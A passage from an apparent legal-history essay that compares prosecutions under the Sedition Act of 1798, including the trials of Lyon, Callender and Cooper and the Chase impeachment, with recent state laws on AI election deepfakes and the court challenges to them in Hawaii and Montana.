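Chase replied that a man cannot call another a murderer and a thief and then excuse himself by saying it was only his opinion. He was right, because the line about the sailor's blood accused Adams of responsibility for a particular death, and colourful language does not turn an accusation into an opinion. But Chase used the point to dismiss Hay's distinction altogether, so the jury was given "professed aristocrat" to judge in the same way as a charge of murder.

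The defence did have one important witness in court, Colonel John Taylor, a Virginia planter and politician. According to Quimbee's *United States v. James Thompson Callender*, the lawyers wanted to ask him whether Adams had approved of monarchy, whether he had disapproved of the system for funding the national debt, and whether he had voted against suspending trade with Britain. Chase made them submit their questions in writing for his inspection, then refused to let Taylor answer. The passage at issue said that Adams was a professed aristocrat and had proved "faithful and serviceable to the British interest". Taylor could support only part of this, and Chase would not let the defence prove one part of a charge by one witness and the rest by another. He also held that Taylor's testimony was not the best evidence. This was reasonable for the vote, which the Senate's journal would show, but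 no journal recorded what Adams said in private about monarchy.

Callender's lawyers eventually walked out, and the jury heard almost nothing about the book except from the prosecutor. It convicted Callender the same day, and Chase sentenced him to nine months in jail and a $200 fine.

### The charges against Chase

The Republicans controlled Congress by 1804, and that year the House impeached Chase. Five of the eight articles of impeachment concerned Callender's trial. One accused Chase of excluding Taylor's testimony on the pretence that Taylor could not prove the whole of a charge, although the charge contained more than one fact. Another listed Chase's demand for written questions, his refusal to postpone the trial and his rudeness to the defence lawyers. A third accused him of letting a man serve on the jury who had said before the trial that such a book must fall under the Sedition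 Act. The articles did not mention Cooper's trial, although Chase had imposed the same standard of proof there. Silencing a witness who was present in court was perhaps easier to present as misconduct than giving a jury a harsh instruction.

Robert Goodloe Harper, who had written the truth defence into the Act, was one of Chase's lawyers. They argued that the ruling on Taylor was correct or, at worst, an honest mistake. On 1 March 1805, 18 of the 34 senators voted to convict on the article about that ruling, a majority but five votes short of the required two-thirds. The Senate also acquitted Chase on every other article. No one with authority over him therefore declared his ruling wrong, but the Federal Judicial Center credits the impeachment with ending the wide-ranging political lectures that judges had been giving to juries.

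### A joke in Newark

The truth defence would not have helped Luther Baldwin, even before a fair judge with generous rules of evidence, because his remark made no factual claim that he could prove. On 27 July 1798, less than two weeks after signing the Act, Adams passed through Newark, New Jersey, and the town fired cannon in his honour. Baldwin had been drinking. Someone remarked that the gunners were firing at the president's backside, and Baldwin said that he did not care if they fired through it. He was federally indicted for seditious words and fined $150.

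The Act punished false "writing", but Baldwin had written nothing and had said nothing false. He had expressed indifference to an imaginary event, and no witness could have proved him right or wrong. Another New Jersey man pleaded guilty after announcing that he would enlist with any French invaders for a shilling a day. This was disloyal, but it was not a false statement about anyone. If the Act could be used against these men, its requirement of falsity did little to limit it.

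### Asking whether a recording is genuine

Many of today's AI content laws use what can be called the authentic-record test: whether a piece of media shows a person saying or doing something that did not happen, and whether a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The test does not depend on whether a political claim is true, which is the question on which Cooper and Callender lost.

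There is a strong case that a law against faked recordings avoids the old defect. In the AI video described earlier, the fictional Governor Ruth Hale appears to confess to taking $10,000 from a paving company. Whether she said those words on camera is the kind of question Hay meant when he talked about the stolen horse, even if her corruption is a matter of opinion and the payment may be difficult to prove. Her diary, the original footage and the file used to make the fake could all help answer it, and a juror's politics should matter much less. In a criminal case the state would have to prove that the recording was false. The accused would not have to prove that Hale was corrupt "to the marrow", because the court would not be trying that question.

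The test also leaves people free to make the accusation in their own voice. Under it, Cooper could have published his handbill and Callender his book, both unchanged, and Baldwin could have told his joke, since none of them pretended to show a recording of Adams. Defenders of these laws can fairly say that this is a different kind of rule from the Sedition Act, not just a milder one.

Falsity is harder to judge when a recording is fake but what it conveys is true. Suppose that Hale wrote in a private email, "Fine, let's close every clinic in the state", and a campaign uses a clone of her voice to read it aloud. Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, covered media depicting "speech or conduct in which the depicted individual did not in fact engage". Hale wrote the sentence but never spoke it, and the Act did not specify whether writing it would count as engaging in that speech. If she had said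 it aloud at an unrecorded dinner, a court could more easily find that she had engaged in the speech, even though the audio would be just as artificial.

Something like this happened in October 2025, when the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The fake Schumer spoke a line about the government shutdown that Schumer had actually said to a reporter.

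An accurate quotation can still deceive listeners when a cloned voice reads it. If Hale wrote the email sarcastically but the clone sounds calm and sincere, every word would be accurate and listeners would still misunderstand what Hale meant. A voice conveys the speaker's meaning, and in a clone that information comes from the person who made it. But a law that forbade all such clips would punish people for conveying something true, which even the Sedition Act, on paper, did not do. A defender of such a law could answer that the campaign can still print the email.

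Re-enactments bring back the problem of having to prove every detail of a charge. Suppose Hale did meet the paving contractor in a car park, two witnesses saw them, and a film-maker uses AI to recreate the scene. The film also shows Hale smiling as she takes an envelope in her left hand, and nobody knows whether she smiled. If one invented gesture makes the footage a depiction of conduct that did not occur, then almost every re-enactment is false, much as Cooper's whole handbill failed if he could not prove where Robbins was born. If small inventions do not matter, a court has to decide which ones are small. And if Hale denies that she was ever in the car park, the court must decide whether the accusation itself is true, much as in the trials of 1800, though with the burden of proof on the other side.

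### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

Satire is the hardest case, and a federal court dealt with it in January 2026. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news website with millions of followers, describes itself as "fake news you can trust". It sued Hawaii in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a resident who posts about politics to a few thousand followers. No one had prosecuted either of them. O'Brien wanted to publish AI-made images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels", and one of President Trump endorsing him for re-election. She said she would keep quiet unless the court protected her.

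In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park set out what Act 191 prohibited. It forbade anyone to distribute "materially deceptive media" recklessly, in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people voted. To count as materially deceptive, an item had to meet four conditions:

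- It was an "advertisement", which the Act defined as almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side. Bumper stickers were an exception.
- It showed a person saying or doing something that they had not said or done.
- It would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that they had.
- Someone had made it with AI, certain machine-learning methods or "digital technology", a term the Act did not define.

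The ban ran from the start of February in every even-numbered year until the general election in November. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, punishable in Hawaii by up to 30 days in jail. A second within five years was a full misdemeanour, and an offence committed with intent to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could also impose fines. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters whom the material was likely to deceive. Candidates who were likely to suffer harm could ask a court to stop the material from being distributed.

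Broadcasters, cable companies and satellite services were exempt unless they had helped to create the material. Online services were exempt unless they knew the material was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. Satire had no exemption. The Motion Picture Association had asked the legislature for one, according to *Hawaii court blocks state’s satire censorship law* (2026), a statement from Alliance Defending Freedom, the Christian legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

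A satirist could still escape the ban by adding a label. Its letters had to be at least as large as any other text, so a joke image with a headline across it needed a disclaimer as big as the headline. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout. Audio needed a spoken warning at the start and another at the end. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to direct viewers to the original.

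Hawaii argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear, because a reasonable person by definition does not believe satire, but it would not rule out enforcing the law against them. Park rejected the argument because readers had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, fact-checkers had examined them seriously, and O'Brien's planned images looked "remarkably like" the governor. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to show that the law arguably covered what they planned to do, so Park was not ruling that all convincing satire met the test. The evidence about the Bee has a weakness, because it does not prove that a reasonable reader would have made the same mistake. But the state's argument was also weak, because it defined satire by whether it fools people, and satire often works by looking very much like the thing it mocks.

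In its First Amendment analysis, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Act 191 singled out speech by its subject and favored some speakers over others. The compulsory label was also a restriction, since a satirist who had to announce the joke would be publishing a different message. Hawaii argued that it was only regulating harmful falsehood, as the law had always done. Judge Park answered that defamation and fraud normally require actual harm, whereas Act 191 required only a risk of it. The Act therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a speech law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

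Park agreed that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but she noted that nothing in the record showed whether legislators had considered any case of a deepfake affecting an election. The law failed the second half of the test because Hawaii could have answered fakes publicly, taught voters to recognise them, or used its existing laws on defamation and on false information about voting. The state's lawyers had conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and they offered no evidence that the existing laws were inadequate.

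She also found the Act overbroad, meaning that its unlawful applications far outweighed its lawful ones. At the hearing, the state's lawyer admitted that the Act covered a private message seen by a single person. The term "digital technology" could cover even a slight alteration to a picture.

Finally, Park held the Act unconstitutionally vague. Her main objection was to the clause about risk, which required a person to estimate, before posting, whether an image might harm a candidate or change someone's vote. Officials then made their own estimate, which could reflect their political bias. She did not base this holding on the words "reasonable viewer", so the authentic-record test was not the main reason the law failed.

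On 30 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to take effect for that year's elections, the court permanently barred the officials from enforcing Act 191. Hawaii did not appeal. In May it agreed to pay more than $118,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Case closed* (2026). California appealed after losing a similar case to the Bee, and in March Dorney (2026) supported the website before the federal appeals court in *Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*. By August the Bee was also suing New Mexico over its labelling rule, according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* (2026).

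### How much the new test repairs

Hawaii tried again within months. On 14 July 2026 Governor Green signed Act 247, published in the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new law keeps the authentic-record test almost unchanged, defining an imitation as "realistic" if a reasonable person would believe that it was authentic, but much else has changed. The law creates grounds for a lawsuit but no new crime. It applies to people who knowingly publish an AI imitation of someone without consent, and only if the imitation causes harm, promotes a product or service, or serves a fraud or another wrong. It exempts parody, satire, criticism and "political or educational expression", as well as documentary and biographical portrayals, even with "some degree of fictionalization". The exemption for portrayals would cover most of the film about the car park.

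These exemptions protect O'Brien, but they may also protect a forger who fakes Hale's confession, calls it political expression, and might be right. To deny the forger an exemption, a court would have to decide what counts as genuine satire or criticism, and judges have no better method for this than Chase had for deciding whether Adams was an aristocrat.

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, looks for an answer in *Hustler v. Falwell*, the 1988 case in which the Supreme Court protected a magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. The parody was a mock liqueur advertisement in which Falwell recalled a drunken encounter with his mother. The case is a good guide to satire that nobody could believe, since the jury found that readers would not take the page as describing real events. It is less helpful with a photorealistic image of a president endorsing a governor, because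 such endorsements are ordinary. The Hustler page also carried small print telling readers not to take it seriously. The joke still worked, so Hawaii's label may have been so damaging partly because of its size.

The "reasonable person" test is also weak. In Act 247, the Hawaii Legislature found that detection rates for deepfakes are as low as 62% "even among experts". If experts can miss more than a third of them, a reasonable person will believate almost any competent fake. The test then separates polished work from crude work rather than deception from mockery. It would allow a clumsy cartoon that falsely accuses Hale of a crime, but might restrict a well-made joke.

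The authentic-record test avoids the problem that defeated Cooper and Callender, because no one has to prove an opinion and the state carries the burden of proof, as long as courts apply it to the kind of fabricated confession legislators designed it for. It works less well for accurate quotations and re-enactments, where a court may have to decide how much of a true story was invented. It is the wrong test for satire because it depends on what viewers might believe rather than on what the publisher claimed. A newspaper that passes off a fake as a leaked recording makes a false claim about its origin, but The Babylon Bee generally does not when it publishes a similar fake under its own name.

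Act 191 could have drawn that distinction through its rules on the distributor's state of mind, but those rules required only that a person had ignored the risk of hurting a candidate or changing votes, not that the person wanted anyone to believe the image was real. O'Brien admitted that her posts might persuade people not to vote for Green, and the same is true of nearly all campaigning against a governor.

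## Malicious intent and harmful tendency

The Sedition Act's second safeguard was its intent requirement. A false attack on the president was a crime only if the writer meant to bring him "into contempt or disrepute" or had another purpose listed in section 2. In older seditious libel cases, the Federal Judicial Center explains, prosecutors only had to show that a publication tended to stir up opposition to the government. This harmful-tendency test, which lawyers call "bad tendency", allows punishment for words that might lead to harm, without proof that any harm occurred. In the 1780s, American state courts, which heard few of these cases, began to put more weight on malicious intent, and the Federalists wrote that change into their Act.

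Malicious intent and harmful tendency can exist separately. A joke can make a president look ridiculous even if its author only wanted a laugh, and a malicious pamphlet may do no damage because nobody reads it. But jurors cannot observe a writer's intent directly. If they infer it from the likely effect of his words, the intent requirement protects him no better than the old tendency test did.

### The trial of Matthew Lyon

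Matthew Lyon, a Vermont Republican whom a Federalist had caned on the House floor, was one of the first people tried under the Act. He had come from Ireland as a penniless boy and worked off his passage for a master who was said to have bought him for a pair of young bulls. He later set up an ironworks and a paper mill, and printed a political paper called *The Scourge of Aristocracy*. In the autumn of 1798 he was running for re-election to Congress.

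*Lyon's Case* (Circuit Court, D. Vermont) reproduces the indictment's three counts. The first concerned a letter that Lyon posted from Philadelphia to a Vermont newspaper on 7 July, a week before Adams signed the Act. The paper printed it after the Act became law. Lyon promised the executive his "zealous and uniform support" whenever he saw it working for the comfort and happiness of the people. But when he saw the public welfare "swallowed up in a continual grasp for power", and in a thirst for "ridiculous pomp, foolish adulation, and selfish avarice", he would not be its "humble advocate". Read literally, the letter described how a congressman would treat good and bad governments, but no reader could have doubted that Lyon thought Adams was running a bad one.

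The other two counts concerned a letter from Joel Barlow, an American poet in France, who blamed Adams and the Senate for the quarrel with the French. Barlow wondered why Congress had not answered one of the president's speeches with "an order to send him to a mad house". Lyon had read the letter aloud at political meetings, and it later appeared as a pamphlet.

According to *Indictment, US v. Matthew Lyon*, Lyon had acted "knowingly wickedly deceitfully and maliciously". The evidence for this was thin. Witnesses said that Lyon had used the Barlow letter for political purposes and had spoken disrespectfully of the administration. Two of them said that his reading at Middletown had caused a tumult, and one had heard a listener say there must be a revolution. When Lyon questioned them, they conceded that there would have been no disturbance if they had not been there. Witnesses also agreed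 that Lyon had opposed printing the letter, although the printer said he had got his copy from Lyon's wife.

Lyon had no legal training, but he spoke for about two hours in his own defence. He argued that the Act was unconstitutional and that the evidence showed only legitimate opposition. To prove that his letter was true, he called the presiding judge, William Paterson, and asked whether he had seen "ridiculous pomp and parade" when he dined with the president. Paterson said he had seen plainness and simplicity. He did not answer when Lyon asked whether Adams's house had more pomp and servants than the tavern at Rutland, where the court was sitting.

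Paterson then told the jury to decide whether Lyon had published the writing and whether he had done so "seditiously". Lyon had admitted publishing the first letter, so only the second question mattered. To answer it, the jurors had to consider whether such language "could have been uttered with any other intent" than to make the president and government odious or contemptible. If it could not, they had to convict. As reported, the charge did not ask them to decide whether anything Lyon had published was false.

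Paterson's question gave the jury no way to separate Lyon's lawful purpose from a criminal one. Lyon wanted to explain to voters why he opposed Adams, and he could hardly do that without lowering their opinion of the president. Paterson did tell the jurors that they had to be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, and jurors infer intent from conduct in every kind of criminal trial. They can safely do so when a man aims a gun at his neighbour and fires, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to shoot a neighbour, but an opposition candidate always has an innocent reason to make the president look bad.

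Lyon thought that people who knew him would be better judges of his intentions. He turned down a delay until May partly because he saw one or two jurors he believed would never agree that he had meant to stir up sedition. The court removed a juror named Board after a deputy sheriff testified that Board had said Lyon would not, or should not, be condemned. In a letter from jail, Lyon called Board the only man on the panel who "knew me enough to judge of my intentions". The court had also removed a juror who had attacked Lyon in a newspaper.

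The jury took about an hour to convict. Paterson sentenced Lyon to four months in prison and a $1,000 fine, plus $60.96 in costs. He said that a member of Congress knew better than anyone why the Act had passed, and that he would have given a harsher sentence if Lyon had not been almost insolvent. Lyon's constituents re-elected him while he was in jail.

### How other courts found intent

Samuel Chase spoke of the intent requirement with more respect. At Thomas Cooper's trial in 1800, he told the jurors that intent "must be plainly manifest" and that without it there was no offence. But he found the proof in the handbill itself, saying Cooper's statements were "directly calculated" to bring Adams into contempt and to turn people's minds against him "on the next election". Chase treated a wish to defeat the president at the polls, which Republicans generally shared, as a sign of criminal intent.

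The prosecutors did much the same. At Cooper's trial, William Rawle argued that Cooper's extracts from public documents were so selective that they were further evidence of his intent to defame. Using the truth defence could therefore strengthen the prosecution's case on intent. At James Callender's trial, the government's lawyer argued that a malicious tone was enough to prove intent. Justice Iredell had assured a grand jury that the Act spared honest mistakes, but tone is a poor guide to honesty, because people can write angrily whether or not they believe what they write.

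### Four AI content laws compared

Current AI content laws differ widely in the mental state they require of a publisher and the kind of harm they cover. The table compares four of them. The descriptions of California's and Michigan's laws follow *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026), filed by lawyers who want a court to strike down Montana's law.

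| Law | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| California (AB 2839) | Distributes the content knowingly and with malice | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects |
| Hawaii (Act 191) | Recklessly disregards the risk of harm | A risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people vote |
| Michigan | Intends to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Reasonably likely to cause that harm |
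| Montana (SB 25) | Knew or should have known that the item was a deepfake, which the law defines partly by an intent to injure a reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter" | None |

California's use of the word "malice" recalls the Sedition Act of 1798. In modern libel cases about public figures, however, malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and has little to do with ill will.

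None of the four laws requires proof that a fake deceived anyone or lost a candidate a vote. According to the 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California's lawyers defended AB 2839 as a restriction on "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm", but the provision on candidates requires only that harm be reasonably likely. There is good reason for this lower standard, because nobody can count the votes that a fake video changed, and a court that waited for proof would get it after the election, if at all.

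Likelihood is a sensible standard for this kind of law, but the laws define the harm too broadly. Any effective criticism, even if true, damages a candidate's "electoral prospects", so finding that a message is likely to cause such damage shows only that it might work. Chase had likewise treated the likely electoral effect of Cooper's handbill as harm.

Michigan's law requires a prosecutor to prove both intent and likely harm, but a competent attack advertisement will usually meet both requirements. Mississippi's criminal law, in the version on FindLaw, applies to anyone who knowingly spreads a fake of someone without consent within 90 days of an election, intending to injure the candidate or "influence the results of an election". Nearly everyone who pays for a political advertisement has the second intent.

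### Bartel's mailers

Montana's law has produced the fullest test so far of an intent clause in this field. In the recitals to Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025), legislators compared a deepfake to a video of someone forced to speak under threat. They warned that "false, negative portrayals" could stay online indefinitely and permanently damage a reputation. They were acting on a prediction, since the bill's sponsor told a committee that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana", according to Monforton and Schulman.

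The ban applies within 60 days of the start of voting. It covers people who sponsor election communications while "working in an official election capacity", which the law does not define. They can use a deepfake if they add a prescribed label, and satire and parody are exempt. The state's campaign regulator, the commissioner of political practices, can impose civil penalties for a first violation. A second violation goes to a prosecutor as a misdemeanour, and a third as a felony with up to two years in prison, which was also the maximum prison term under section 2 of the Sedition Act. A candidate can ask a court to stop a deepfake without proving damage, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

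In the spring of 2026 Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, used AI-made or altered images in mailers against candidates in his own party's primaries. He sent them through a political committee called Accountability in State Government. Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* describes the mailers. Two added pride flags and pronoun badges to real photographs of Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for a House seat, and Representative Eric Albus, who was running for the state Senate. A third showed Representative Llew Jones beside a petrol pump that priced fuel at an "arm" and a "leg".

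The flags referred to votes for House Bill 9, which pays for grants to museums, symphonies and other cultural bodies across Montana. The mailers accused Carlson and Albus of funding organisations that pushed "woke nonsense". The bill passed the state House by 95 votes to 5 in 2023, and Bartel, then a state senator, also voted for it. His lawyer said Bartel now realised this was a mistake. Albus said he had voted against all the gender ideology bills that session and that some of the grant money went to an arts council in his area.

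Carlson and Albus complained to the commissioner, Christopher Gallus, and a third complaint concerned the petrol pump. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, all three came from candidates, but *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a case page by Bartel's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, refers to candidates "and their political allies". Carlson's complaint, dated 20 April, repeated the statute's words about intent. On 29 April Gallus wrote to Bartel about the investigation and gave him a deadline to respond.

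Bartel and his committee sued Gallus, Montana attorney general Austin Knudsen and a county attorney on 6 May. Carlson thought the lawsuit missed the point of the law. The law "doesn't even say they can't lie about me", she told the *Daily Montanan*; it only required the sender to disclose the alteration. She called the manipulation of her photograph "a form of identity theft".

The state argued in court that Bartel had nothing to fear, because his mailers were clearly satire. On 20 August, the day before the hearing, Gallus agreed in a declaration to the court that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" and qualified for the exemption, and wrote that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. Gallus reached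 his conclusion four months after Carlson complained, when the primary was already over.

On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a party while a case continues. She held that the promised dismissals had not ended the dispute. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the earlier complaints and the commissioner's actions persuaded Watters that Bartel's fear of enforcement was legitimate.

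Watters found that the law restricted speech by its content and viewpoint, favouring one side of a question, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. She accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest, so Bartel was likely to win.

The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited judges' power to block a government policy on behalf of people who have not sued. Gallus and Knudsen could therefore still enforce the law against any other Montanan during the general election campaign. AI Challenge Watch lists the case as active and records no later ruling.

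### The wording of 1798 and of 2025

The Sedition Act of 1798 punished false writing published "with intent to defame" the government or the president. Montana's definition of a deepfake requires an "intent to injure the reputation of the candidate or party", or otherwise to deceive a voter. Defaming someone means injuring their reputation, so Montana's drafters restated part of the Sedition Act in plainer English, presumably unintentionally.

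Unlike the Sedition Act, Montana's law protects challengers as well as officeholders. The word "otherwise" also helps the state's case. It can be read to mean that injuring a reputation is one of several ways to deceive a voter, in which case the law arguably applies only to people who mean to injure by deceit. A careful court could adopt that reading and spare many honest critics. But the law joins the two purposes with "or", so Carlson had to allege only one of them.

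Montana's law requires less proof of the publisher's own intent than the Sedition Act did. The Sedition Act applied to a publisher who himself intended to defame. Montana's law makes intent part of the definition of a deepfake, and the sponsor is liable if he "knew or should have known" that the item was one. On one reading, a committee treasurer who approves a consultant's malicious deepfake without looking closely breaks the law because he should have noticed the consultant's malice, even if he had none himself.

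### Whether intent spares the honest critic

Suppose Governor Ruth Hale closed six rural clinics, and her opponent pays for an advertisement with genuine footage of the locked doors. Every word and picture is accurate, and he runs it to make voters think worse of her. He intends to injure her reputation just as much as someone who falsely accuses her of taking a bribe. Proof of that intent therefore does not help a court tell which of her critics are honest.

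Bartel told the court that his intent was to "comment on and criticize" voting records. He probably meant it, but criticism of a candidate's record during a primary is supposed to reduce support for that candidate. Lyon's similar claim that he was engaged in legitimate opposition did not help him.

Monforton and Schulman's *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes a broader objection. It quotes an opinion from a 2007 Supreme Court case on campaign advertising, which said that free speech needs "breathing space" and that an intent test provides none. The objection is partly practical, because a speaker has to decide whether to publish before anyone has ruled on his motives, and the person most likely to complain is the candidate he has attacked, who will rarely think the speaker meant well.

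The intent clause may have harmed Montana's defence. Bartel's lawyers argued that a law aimed at intent to injure leaves people free to fake a flattering picture of a candidate. They said the state had not defended this difference, and Watters later found the law viewpoint-based.

Intent requirements can work better when they name a purpose that honest critics do not have. Hale's opponent does not want to make voters believe that a fabricated recording is genuine, or to send them to the polls on the wrong day. A law that required one of those purposes would not apply to his advertisement, however much he disliked her. It would also have given Bartel a good defence over the petrol pump, which nobody was meant to take literally. The altered photographs would be a closer case, since a voter could easily believe that a candidate had once held a pride flag.

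### The reply that the law also requires a fake

Defenders of these laws have a strong reply to the comparison with Lyon. Montana punishes an intent to injure only when someone has also made or altered media so that it misrepresents a real person, which Hale's opponent has not done. Lyon's letter and Cooper's handbill would both have been legal under such a law. Forgery law similarly requires a prosecutor to prove a dishonest purpose as well as a false document, and the purpose requirement narrows the crime. Lyon's jury had no fabricated object to examine, so the case against him rested almost entirely on his supposed intent.

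Carlson pointed out that Bartel could also have complied easily by labelling the mailers. His lawyers answered that the label would undermine the message. His planned advertisement about a senator's vote to raise the petrol tax would have had to state that it depicted conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", although the vote was real.

The reply is convincing only if the law defines a fake tightly, and Montana's definition is loose. An altered image can qualify either because it shows something that never happened or because it gives a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. The state told the court that reasonable people will usually recognise a deepfake when they see one. But in Bartel's case, the state called the images "visual metaphors", while Carlson believed that the one of her falsified her photograph and broke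 the law.

Montana's definition of AI-generated content also includes text. Suppose a campaign worker has a chatbot write a leaflet falsely describing how Hale took an envelope of cash from a paving company. The leaflet arguably depicts her doing something that did not occur. If a court accepted that reading, the offence would consist of a false written accusation and an intent to injure a politician's reputation, much as it did in 1798. A court might well reject it, because the prescribed label has options for an image, audio, video or multimedia but none for text, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of pictures and recordings. But the definition explicitly includes text, so a campaign worker who drafts leaflets with a chatbot has to decide whether to rely on its omission from the label.

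## Selective enforcement: who was prosecuted, 1798 to 1812

Most political newspapers of the 1790s printed something that a hostile jury could have called false and malicious, so the government had many printers it could charge, and it overwhelmingly chose Republicans. Published totals of those charged range from 14 to 126, mainly because historians have counted different things.

### Fourteen, thirty or 126

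For decades most historians followed James Morton Smith, who in 1956 counted 14 people charged under the Sedition Act and three more charged with seditious libel under the common law. A few others said 15 or 17. *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798* (Bird 2016) points out that the *Aurora* had counted 22 prosecutions as early as October 1799.

Wendell Bird, a lawyer and historian, found the missing cases in two sets of records. One was the papers of Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state, who directed enforcement because the attorney general worked only part-time. The handwritten papers fill 69 rolls of microfilm, and nobody writing about the Act had read them all. Historians regularly cited a dozen of Pickering's letters about the known cases. Bird found another dozen on those cases and 18 more about prosecutions, attempted indictments and orders to prosecute that no one had described,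 according to the extracts in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 1*.

The other set came from the federal court in Philadelphia. In early 1799 farmers in eastern Pennsylvania obstructed the officials who came to measure their houses for a new federal tax, and John Fries led armed men who freed about twenty prisoners from a federal marshal. Historians knew that the government had tried Fries and others for treason, but Bird noticed that it had brought all the lesser charges under the Sedition Act, mostly under section 1, which covered conspiracies to oppose the government.

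| Group | Defendants | What the government charged them over |
|---|---|---|
| Cases historians already knew | 14 | Publications, spoken remarks, petitions and a liberty pole |
| Cases Bird added under section 2 | 16 or 17 | Mostly publications and spoken remarks |
| Fries cases under section 1 | 83 | Conspiring to obstruct the government |

Two sets of extracts from Bird's article, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 2* and *Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 3*, differ by one in their counts for the second group. The additions total 22 cases, as Legal History Blog (2016) also reports. In a later book, Bird raised the overall total to 51 cases and 126 defendants. Schafer, in *First Amendment News 277*, describes the 51 as indictments, while Brenda Wineapple's review in The New York Review of Books seems to include prosecutions that were only anticipated. The 2016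 figures are easier to use because readers can separate the groups.

The right figure for a claim about punishing critics is about 30, which counts Matthew Lyon twice because prosecutors charged him a second time. In 2005, the Federal Judicial Center counted at least 26. The larger figure of 126 measures how widely the government used the statute. It is not a count of people tried for what they said, because it includes the section 1 cases, which Bird writes "were not of words or publications".

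There is a case for counting the Fries Rebellion prosecutions anyway. Paul Douglas Newman, the leading historian of the rebellion, found that the protesters objected to the tax on constitutional grounds and harmed no federal official. But Fries's followers used a show of force to free prisoners from a marshal, which a government can punish without a sedition law. Wineapple thinks it may be a stretch to connect the Sedition Act with the rebellion, though she accepts that six of the related prosecutions involved speech or the press.

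Thirty people was still a large number for a country of about 5.3 million, the population given in *Judging A Book* (Richardson, 2020). The same share of today's population would be roughly 1,900 people.

### Editors, a congressman and a wandering labourer

Nine of the 14 defendants already known to historians wrote for, edited or owned opposition publications. They included Thomas Adams of Boston's *Independent Chronicle*; William Duane, who had succeeded Benjamin Franklin Bache at the *Aurora*; and Ann Greenleaf of the New York *Argus*. These three papers served the country's largest northern cities. The nine also included Charles Holt of the New London *Bee* in Connecticut, Anthony Haswell of the *Vermont Gazette*, Lyon, Thomas Cooper and James Callender.

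The government did not win every case. Thomas Adams died before trial, and the case against Greenleaf was dismissed. Duane was charged four times, because Pickering ordered a new indictment whenever he thought the *Aurora* had printed another seditious libel, but Duane avoided trial.

The Federal Judicial Center counts seven seditious libel proceedings in Vermont's federal court, all about Lyon's publications or other people's defences of him. Haswell had printed an advertisement asking for money to help pay Lyon's fine. Samuel Shaw, who later sat in Congress, was charged over the Barlow letter, which had helped convict Lyon, but was acquitted in May 1800. Prosecutors charged Lyon again in October 1799 for writing about his trial and his treatment in jail, but he had left the state by the time a deputy marshal went looking for him.

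Officials could also punish Lyon's supporters without using the Act. John Ogden, a clergyman who appealed to the president on Lyon's behalf, spent about four months in a Connecticut jail over an old debt to Oliver Wolcott, Adams's treasury secretary. Wolcott's brother eventually decided keeping "so worthless a fellow" locked up was not worth the money.

Some of the accused had attacked the Sedition Act itself. Jedidiah Peck, a New York state legislator, circulated petitions that called it unconstitutional, and prosecutors charged him but later dropped the case. In Pennsylvania a grand jury accused Morris Llewellyn and four other men of raising a liberty pole, a tall post that had been a symbol of protest since before the Revolution. Their sign read "the constitution sacred, no gag law, liberty or death". The grand jury called the sign a false, scandalous and malicious writing, and also accused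 the men of conspiring to impede the Sedition Act. Pickering thought it was seditious merely to question whether the Act was constitutional.

Other defendants had no newspaper and little influence. Jacob Greenawalt, a Pennsylvanian, threatened to tie a tax assessor to a liberty pole and called government officers "mean and dirty ragamuffins". He had to post a $2,000 bond for a year's good behaviour, equal to the maximum fine under section 2. Luther Baldwin was charged over a joke about the president's backside, as was Brown Clark, who had joined in.

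The heaviest prison sentence went to David Brown, a poor labourer who travelled around Massachusetts giving political speeches. In 1798 he led a group in Dedham that put up a liberty pole. Slack and Solomon reproduce its sign, which condemned the Sedition Act and the land tax, called for the downfall of America's "Tyrants", and ended "peace and retirement to the President; Long Live the Vice President". Brown pleaded guilty and received 18 months in prison and a $400 fine. He could not pay the fine, so he stayed in prison for more than two years.

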